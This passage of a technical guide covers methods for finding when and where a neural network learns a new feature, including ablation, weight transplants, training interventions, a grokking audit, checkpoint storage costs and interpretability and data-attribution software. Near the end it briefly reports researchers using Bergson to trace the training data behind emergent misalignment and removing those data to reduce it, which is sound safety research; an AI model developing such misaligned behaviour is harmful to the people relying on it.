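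|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction from the activations | The behaviour depends on the direction at this checkpoint (necessity) | Whether the network needed it in order to learn the behaviour |
| Copy part of the weight difference into the earlier model | This part is enough, given the earlier model's other weights (sufficiency) | Whether another part would also be enough |
| Copy everything except that part, and the behaviour does not appear | The earlier model cannot gain the behaviour without that part (necessity) | Which weights inside the part matter |
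| Block a mechanism during training | The ability depends on the mechanism forming (cause) | Whether the block also damaged something else |
| Supply or strengthen a mechanism during training | The mechanism makes the ability appear sooner (cause) | Whether the ability could develop without it |

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction d of length one from an activation h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

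h ← h − (h·d)d.

Removing the direction d = (1, 0) from h = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). This should do much more damage than removing random directions of similar strength. To test whether the feature is new, the researcher repeats the experiment at the earlier checkpoint, using the best candidate direction there.

A component may do a job even if removing it does no damage, because other components can take over. The transformer that Singh and colleagues studied had eight attention heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head hardly changed it. With only the strongest head left on in that layer, the model reached 98% accuracy, and several other heads also did well alone. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend removing heads one at a time and also switching off all but one.

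Removing a structure can also make it seem more important than it is. Chen and colleagues warn that a structure can become vestigial, like the human tailbone, so that the network no longer relies on it but removing it still disrupts the parts that developed around it. Replacing the component along d with its average value, instead of zero, makes such disruption less likely.

### Transplanting part of the weight difference

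Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest part of a weight difference that carries a skill. They built a grafted model

θ_graft = θ_before + γ ⊙ Δθ,

where γ contains a 1 for each weight to copy from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. They started with the weights that had moved most and adjusted γ by gradient descent to lower the loss on the task.

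They tested this on the language model RoBERTa-base, using tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Copying at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, gave an average score of 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0% for the fully fine-tuned models. On two-sentence tasks, the scores were 80.9% and 84.3%. When this few weights were copied, choosing the ones that had changed most worked much worse, so the size of a change was again a poor guide to its importance.

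Small grafts worked for models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, the usual choice for large models, they worked only when the researchers added a penalty on weight movement. The search for γ also uses the task's correct answers, so some of the performance could come from the search itself. Running the same search on the weight difference from an unrelated task would show how much.

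Nief and colleagues ran a model with its original weights on some tokens and its fine-tuned weights on others. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly matched the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two positions left accuracy near zero, so they were necessary in at least one of the two.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, transplant the weights of a single attention head or neuron and compute

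(F_patched − F_before) / (F_after − F_before),

where F measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with following instructions. If fine-tuning raises F from 0.2 to 0.7 and one head's new weights raise it to 0.3, that head accounts for 20% of the change. Copying a head's activations instead could give it credit for signals that it merely passes on from earlier layers. But F describes an internal state, so a high score still needs a check against the model's outputs.

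Transplanting one component at a time can fail to reveal the cause of a change when several components have to work together. For example, the two-weight network from the section on gradient norms multiplies its input by a and then by b. Training raises both weights from 0.01 to 1, which raises the output for an input of 1 from 0.0001 to 1. Transplanting either weight alone gives an output of only 0.01, while transplanting both gives 1. It is therefore worth transplanting groups of components too.

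### Intervening during training

As with the induction heads in the first section, testing whether an ability depends on a mechanism forming means changing the training itself. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT by adding a term to the loss:

L + λ × (attention paid to grammatically related words).

A positive λ suppresses this attention pattern and a negative λ encourages it.

| Training | Grammar accuracy at step 100,000 | Loss |
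|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74% | 1.77 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 67% | 2.02 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 74% | 2.39 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 1.75 |

Suppressing the pattern prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the ability normally depends on the pattern. But accuracy still reached 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the model solved some of the test another way. The overall loss was also worse, so accuracy may have been lower partly because the model was weaker in general. Penalising an unrelated attention pattern to a similar degree would help test this.

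Timing complicates such experiments. Chen and colleagues got the worst models when they lifted the suppression in the middle of another transition, rather than before or after it.

Singh and colleagues took the opposite approach and supplied parts of a mechanism from the start of training, a method they call clamping. An induction head needs an earlier head that copies information from the previous token. When they supplied a perfect version of this copying step, the sudden drop in loss took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The slow formation of the copying step had therefore been delaying the rest of the mechanism.

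### Changes that can look like a new feature

A learning-rate schedule can produce a sudden improvement without the network gaining a feature. In the direction with loss 5a² from the section on splitting the loss, a learning rate of 0.2 keeps a bouncing between 1 and −1. If the rate falls to 0.1, the next step takes a to 0 and the loss disappears. One way to check for this is to fork the run just before the change and keep the learning rate constant. If the change no longer happens, or if it moves whenever the schedule moves, the schedule is the likely cause.

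Weight decay alone can change an update spectrum or shrink a matrix's singular values. With AdamW, the researcher can calculate the weight decay in each update and subtract it. If the signal disappears, it came directly from weight decay. If it remains, the researcher still needs a control with the same weight decay, because earlier decay also affects later gradients.

Rescaling can change both weights and gradients without changing what the network computes. In the first section's example, a neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold. The gradients of the incoming weights then become ten times smaller, and those of the outgoing weights ten times larger. Rescaling can be detected by checking the outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which stay the same while the weight measurements jump. Scaling every neuron's incoming weights to length one, and adjusting its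 outgoing weights to match, removes the differences caused by rescaling.

A feature that looks new may be an old one that has grown large enough to detect or rotated away from its earlier direction. Checking for the later direction in the earlier checkpoint's activations will detect growth but miss rotation. For example, if a feature's direction moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the earlier activations have no component along the new direction, so the feature looks new. A fresh probe trained on the earlier activations would still find it. The probe's result needs to be compared with a baseline from before the network was trained. The model's outputs can't replace the probe because they also depend on the readout.

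Metrics with a threshold can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Plotting the log-probability of the correct answer would show the steady progress. Barez and colleagues conclude that threshold metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. Chen and colleagues still found the transitions in their study when they used continuous measures, and when they plotted against the size of the weights instead of the training step.

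Finally, a sharp change can come from several gradual ones. If a mechanism's output is the product of three parts, raising each part from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 raises the output from 0.008 to 0.125 to 0.512. Singh and colleagues found something similar in their transformer, where the parts were the previous-token step, matching and copying. When they supplied everything except copying, or everything except matching, the loss fell smoothly without a plateau. More image classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching.

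The interaction between the parts explains this sharp change better than the gradual development of many heads, the explanation Barez and colleagues give, because the change also occurred when Singh and colleagues left only one head active in the second layer. In such a case the new ability is real but has no single starting date, so the researcher should date each part separately.

### The *At-Grok* audit

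Even if a change is real, a measurement taken in the middle of it can misrepresent the result. In July 2026, *At-Grok Is Not Converged* examined this for the effective rank of a network's embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into a vector. Effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

It equals 1 if one singular direction contains everything and k if k directions share it equally. For diag(1.0, 0.3), it is 1.33.

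The main experiments trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with the total size of the weights held at different fixed values. The audit took 90% test accuracy as the moment of grokking. In the addition networks that generalised fastest, the effective rank was about 50 at that moment and eventually fell to about 7. Other measures of rank were also too high:

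| Network | Measure | Value at grokking compared with final value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, fixed weight size | Effective rank | 3–5 times |
| Simple network, ordinary weight decay | Effective rank | 2.5–2.6 times |
| Simple network, ordinary weight decay | Participation ratio | 2.2 times |
| Simple network, ordinary weight decay | Stable rank | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Transformer | Effective rank | 1.3–1.5 times |

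Snapshots can also hide differences between runs. At two neighbouring weight sizes, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at grokking but ended at 42 and 12. In the simple networks, the rank typically took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as grokking had taken.

The delay depended on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking. Adding layer normalisation reduced this to 25%, although the comparison used few seeds. Other measures can change earlier. The audit cites a study in which a measure of synchronisation between the network's waves reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. So whether the internal change comes before or after the change in behaviour can depend on what the researcher measures.

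The audit recommends these checks:

- Record when accuracy rises and when the internal measure settles as separate dates.
- Leave out runs that never fully generalise when comparing settings.
- Mark runs that ended before the measure settled.
- Check that the final value has stopped changing.
- Draw no conclusion about the order of settings if there are too few of them or their values are tied.

The fourth check matters because long training doesn't guarantee a stable value. In one group of networks, the rank stayed near 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later as the weights doubled in size. The last check also came from experience. On addition, the correlation between weight size and the time at which the rank settled was 0.95 with five weight sizes, but only 0.29 with nine.

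The audit identifies no published study that drew a wrong conclusion from such a snapshot, and its networks are tiny. Its checks are still sensible for larger models, but nobody knows how long the measures would take to settle in those models.

### From an alarm to a verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A detector fires in 9 of 10 runs that learn a new feature and in 2 of 10 controls. If p is the chance of a real change before the alarm, the chance after it is

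0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

| Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 4% |

The same alarm is therefore less likely to indicate a new feature when new features are rare. Twenty runs also leave the detector's error rates uncertain. Two false alarms in ten controls are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. Because of this uncertainty alone, if the chance of a new feature was 10% before the alarm, it could be anywhere from 15% to 80% afterwards. Monitoring more layers also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten layers and independent errors, a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate per layer would fire in at least one layer in 89% of runs that have no new feature.

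Suppose this detector fires at step 6,000 of a small language model's training and points to layer 5. The researcher suspects a feature for whether a quotation is still open. About one in ten earlier alarms-free periods of this length contained a new feature, so the chance is now 33%. The checks give these results:

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Control with quotation marks in random places, five seeds | The feature never appears |
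| Original data, five seeds | The feature appears every time, between steps 5,000 and 8,000 |
| Shift test with N = 19 | The true alignment beats all 38 others |
| Fresh probes on held-out text | 54% accuracy before training, 55% at step 5,500 and 94% at step 6,500 |
| Fork with a constant learning rate | The change still happens |
| Removing the direction at step 6,500 | Correct closing marks fall from 90% to 61%, or to 89% for random directions |
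| Copying layer 5's changes into the step-5,500 model | Correct closing marks rise from 52% to 80% |
| Suppressing the feature until step 9,000 | Correct closing marks stay near 55%, then rise after the suppression ends |

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a change is real by how many times more often real changes pass it than false ones do. The alarm raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:2. A check that real changes pass eight times as often would raise them to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Multiplying is valid only if the checks give wrong results for different reasons. If a change in the learning rate could make a false change pass two checks, those two should not count as independent evidence.

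The researcher can reasonably conclude that the model learned a new feature between steps 5,500 and 6,500 and that correct punctuation depends on it. Layer 5's changes account for 28 of the 38 percentage points gained, so other layers probably contributed. If the probe had already reached 93% at step 5,500, the model would have had the information before the alarm and only later begun to use it.

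## Choosing a method by access, cost and software

Access narrows the choice of method first, and storage and software narrow it further. A researcher who has only two models can find where a change occurred but not when. Controlling the training run makes it possible to record almost anything, but the researcher then has to decide what is worth storing.

### Three levels of access

Each level in the table also allows the methods of the levels above it.

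| Access | Method | What it returns | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | SVD of the weight difference | The directions that changed most in each matrix | None to find them, varied text to interpret them |
| Two models | Diff Mining | Tokens that the later model favours | Ordinary text |
| Two models | Introspection adapter | A description in words | None for the new model, but many fine-tunes of the same base to train the adapter |
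| Two models | Two-model crosscoder | Shared and exclusive features | Text on which the features are active |
| Two models | Weight transplants | The part of the difference that carries a behaviour | A test of the behaviour |
| Checkpoints | Parameter-trajectory crosscoder | Groups of tokens whose output weights change together, with dates | None |
| Checkpoints | Activation crosscoder | Features, with dates | The same text for every checkpoint |
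| Checkpoints | Local learning coefficient, susceptibilities | How tightly the data constrain the weights, and which tokens matter to which component | A sample of the training data |
| Checkpoints | POLCA | Groups of examples learned together, with dates | Examples with a loss |
| Checkpoints | TracIn | Training examples behind a prediction | The training data |
| Full control | Gradient norms, frequent update spectra | An approximate date | None beyond the run itself |
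| Full control | Per-example gradients | Which examples moved which weights | The training data, in order |
| Full control | Control runs, forks and blocked mechanisms | Whether a change is real and what caused it | The training data and a suitable control |

Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch without a base model by decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others, so this is worth trying only when there is no base model to subtract.

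### What the records cost

Storing the 292,000 per-example updates from the 2023 experiment took 882 gigabytes. That is about 3 megabytes per update, or four bytes for each of roughly 755,000 weights. For a model with a billion weights, each update would take 4 gigabytes, and 292,000 of them would take about 1.2 petabytes. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $18,000.

Larger runs also have far more examples. The 2023 researchers estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 would need 490 exabytes of storage, which they considered feasible for a large distributed database. At the same price, the disks alone would cost about $7 billion.

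Other records of a billion-weight model are much smaller. These figures assume four bytes per number:

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| 292,000 full gradients | 1.2 petabytes |
| 292,000 gradients, compressed to 1,024 numbers for each of 64 matrices | 77 gigabytes |
| 154 checkpoints, weights only | 616 gigabytes |
| 154 checkpoints with Adam's two running averages | 1.8 terabytes |
| Pythia-1B's readout at 32 checkpoints | 13 gigabytes |

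The compression in the second row is random projection, which mixes the weights within each matrix, as in Traceprop. The record can still show which matrix an example affected, but not which neuron. Storing compressed gradients for the about 146 million passages used in Pythia's pretraining would take 38 terabytes at this rate.

Saving only selected layers avoids the mixing, but requires knowing in advance which layers to examine. For fine-tuning, one can also train a LoRA adapter and record only its gradients, which take up orders of magnitude less space than the full model's.

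Saving Adam's running averages triples the size of a checkpoint, but they are worth keeping for tracing updates to examples, and they make it possible to restart training from the checkpoint. If the researcher also saves the data order and random seeds, and the training program is deterministic, rerunning it can recreate any gradient later. This avoids most of the storage, and the researcher only has to recompute the stretches of training that turn out to be interesting.

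Closely spaced checkpoints should contain the four-byte copy of the weights that the training program uses, because rounding to bfloat16 can hide small changes.

### When to save checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints can easily miss a short early change, such as the reorganisation of Pythia's readout that He and colleagues found. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, so 110 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 1,300 steps apart, and only one would fall between steps 512 and 1,600. Saving a checkpoint each time the step number grows by 10% also produces about 110 checkpoints, but 12 of them fall in that window.

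The gaps between checkpoints keep growing. By step 100,000 they reach 10,000 steps, which is too coarse to capture a sudden late change. A maximum gap is therefore sensible, as are extra checkpoints around planned changes to the data or the learning rate.

For a billion-weight model, 110 checkpoints without the optimizer state take up 440 gigabytes. Adding the optimizer state to every tenth checkpoint raises the total to about 530 gigabytes and lets the researcher replay any part of the run.

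Several organisations have published checkpoints from their own training runs:

| Suite | Models | Checkpoint spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 14 million to 12 billion weights | Step 0, powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Nine more seeds for five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million weights | Same as Pythia |
| Amber (LLM360, 2023) | 7 billion weights | 360 checkpoints, about 3.5 billion tokens apart |
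| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | 7 billion weights | Every 1,000 steps, about 4 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, 2025) | 3 billion weights | Every 40,000 steps, about 94 billion tokens |

If induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in these models, as in the first section's example, Pythia, Amber and OLMo would each have one checkpoint from that period and SmolLM3 would have none. Pythia is the best choice for studying the first thousand steps, and PolyPythias is useful for checking whether a change happens at the same point in training across seeds. OLMo-2-7B's public checkpoints miss the very start of training. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, from late 2025, also includes checkpoints from later stages such as fine-tuning.

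Public checkpoints in the usual format contain only weights. One exception is *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, a run saved at step 0 and then twice per pass through the data. It is small enough for trying out methods that need Adam's averages.

### Software for comparing models

aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit* offers one interface to nine methods for comparing two models, including Diff Mining, crosscoders, principal component analysis and a measure of where the models' predictions differ most. Crosscoders and other trained dictionaries first need a large store of activations from both models, while methods such as Diff Mining can run immediately. The toolkit includes a method published in 2026, so its developers have worked on it recently. It has no numbered releases, so users should record the exact version of the code.

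The toolkit can also test whether a method is worth using. One AI agent sees the method's results, questions both models and guesses what the fine-tuning taught. A second agent makes the same guess but can only question the models. If the first agent does no better than the second, the method has added nothing useful.

Only one of the nine methods works directly on the weights. It amplifies the weight difference from a LoRA update. Zhong and Raghunathan have released the code for WeightWatch, which uses SVD. The decomposition itself takes a few lines with any numerical library, so their code is mainly useful for monitoring.

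He et al. have released the code for parameter-trajectory crosscoding, along with their dictionaries and the checkpoints of their small models, so someone studying Pythia's readout can start from an existing dictionary. For POLCA, Kangaslahti et al. used two general-purpose tools, the CoLA library to find the Hessian directions and HDBSCAN to group the examples. Computing the projected losses between these steps requires only gradients and saved weights. These research programs were written for particular experiments, so applying them to another architecture may take some work.

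For learning the basic methods, Barez and colleagues have published notebooks that reproduce important findings from their survey.

### Software for the loss surface

The main tool is devinterp, made by the research organisation Timaeus and described in *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026). Version 2.0 computes the local learning coefficient, susceptibilities and the Bayesian influence function, for a whole model or for parts such as one attention head. It can select the parts automatically in more than 85 types of Hugging Face model. It is designed for language models that predict the next token, so other networks need custom code. Scripts written for version 1 need changes because version 2 replaced the main functions.

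The library saves the loss on every token for every sample of the weights, so the researcher can calculate several measures from one sampling run. The example settings draw 800 samples, so the losses for a million tokens take up 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Susceptibilities require a separate run for each component, so the losses for all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B would take up about 460 gigabytes per checkpoint. The example settings may not suit a new model.

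### Libraries for tracing training data

Four libraries cover most of the published methods for tracing behaviour to data:

| Library | What it computes | Models | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson | Influence functions, TRAK and methods that follow the training run | Hugging Face language models, up to 70 billion weights or more | 2.4.0, October 2026 |
| dattri | Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and others | PyTorch models, with benchmarks up to GPT-2 | 0.3.0, February 2026 |
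| Kronfluence | Influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC | PyTorch models with linear or convolutional layers, up to 8 billion weights | 1.0.1, July 2024 |
| TRAK | TRAK scores | PyTorch models | 0.3.2, probably 2023 or later |

The dates for *dattri* and *kronfluence* come from their pages on DepScope, an index of software packages. The download page for TRAK's package, *traker*, gives no date. But its developers built the current version with a Python release from mid-2023, so they have probably not updated it for a long time.

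TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compares randomly projected gradients and can average the results over several trained models. Bergson also computes TRAK scores, so there is little reason to start a new project with the older TRAK package. Kronfluence also handles the convolutional layers common in image models, according to its ecosyste.ms page. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most convenient library for comparing many methods on a small model, and it is the only one of the four that lists the checkpoint version of TracIn by name.

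Bergson is the best starting point for language models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the software's main methods by the training records they need. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, each need one checkpoint. SOURCE needs a handful and treats training as a few segments, each with constant gradients and curvature. MAGIC needs the whole run because it backpropagates through every training step. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so researchers can use SOURCE and MAGIC on these models only for fine-tuning they run themselves.

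EleutherAI's *Bergson* page compares the methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2. Each method's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of retraining on different subsets of the data.

| Method | Records needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Whole run | 0.931 |
| EK-FAC, refined with ASTRA | One checkpoint | 0.685 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.473 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.454 |
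| TrackStar, without optimizer state | One checkpoint | 0.276 |
| BM25 keyword search | Training text only | 0.220 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | One checkpoint | 0.156 |
| TRAK | Eight trained models | 0.138 |

Keyword search did better than two of the gradient methods without using the model, so it is worth running first. The extra checkpoints in SOURCE made almost no difference in this test, while ASTRA, which handles the Hessian more accurately, helped a lot. But the test covers only the finished model, and checkpoints are still necessary for finding out when an example had its effect.

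MAGIC is accurate but needs a lot of storage and computation. For a run of N steps, Bergson can store about √N intermediate states, or about log N if it repeats more of the computation. With 10,000 steps and a billion weights, that is roughly 100 states (1.2 terabytes) or 13 states (160 gigabytes). LoRA makes MAGIC practical for larger models. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to trace the biology knowledge that a 7-billion-weight model gained from 130 million tokens. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

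MAGIC is less suitable for the start of pretraining, when many features first appear. It works well only if the final model responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and EleutherAI warns that this is often untrue for early steps. Bergson has a command to estimate the smoothness before running the full calculation.

Bergson can record gradients during training by attaching to Hugging Face's training program, which makes training about 17% slower. Quirke's *Bergson Documentation* lists options to record only chosen matrices, separate the gradients by attention head and load the optimizer state. Bergson can also trace behaviours that have no single correct answer, using scores that another language model gives to sampled replies. Quirke and colleagues report that researchers used this method to find the data behind a case of emergent misalignment. In some cases, removing those data reduced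 the misalignment at least as much as a leading filter for harmful content did.

### Steps without a ready tool

None of these packages lists a function for the spectrum of successive weight updates, although the calculation is short. The checks from the previous section, including the shift test, the forked runs and the weight transplants, also need custom code. The libraries mostly analyse one model or pair at a time, so the researcher must repeat the analysis across checkpoints with the same settings and line up the results.

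Another missing step is to trace a direction in a weight difference back to the examples that produced it. The mathematics is simple. If u and v are the output and input directions for a singular value σ of ΔW, the sum of outer products from the first section gives

σ = uᵀΔWv = −Σₜ ηₜ(u·δₜ)(v·xₜ).

Under plain gradient descent, each example therefore contributes a definite share of the singular value. In the two-by-two layer, each of A's ten steps contributes 0.1 to the singular value of 1.0, and B's three steps contribute nothing. Computing the shares takes only two dot products per token, so gradients don't need to be stored. For 1,280 directions, the number WeightWatch would use in a 32-layer model, the shares of 292,000 examples would take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

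The directions are known only after training, so the researcher would have to replay the run or estimate the shares from checkpoints. With AdamW, the formula would also have to include momentum, weight decay and the separate rescaling of each weight's update. Bergson can already rescale gradients with Adam's running average of squared gradients, but the rest would need new code.
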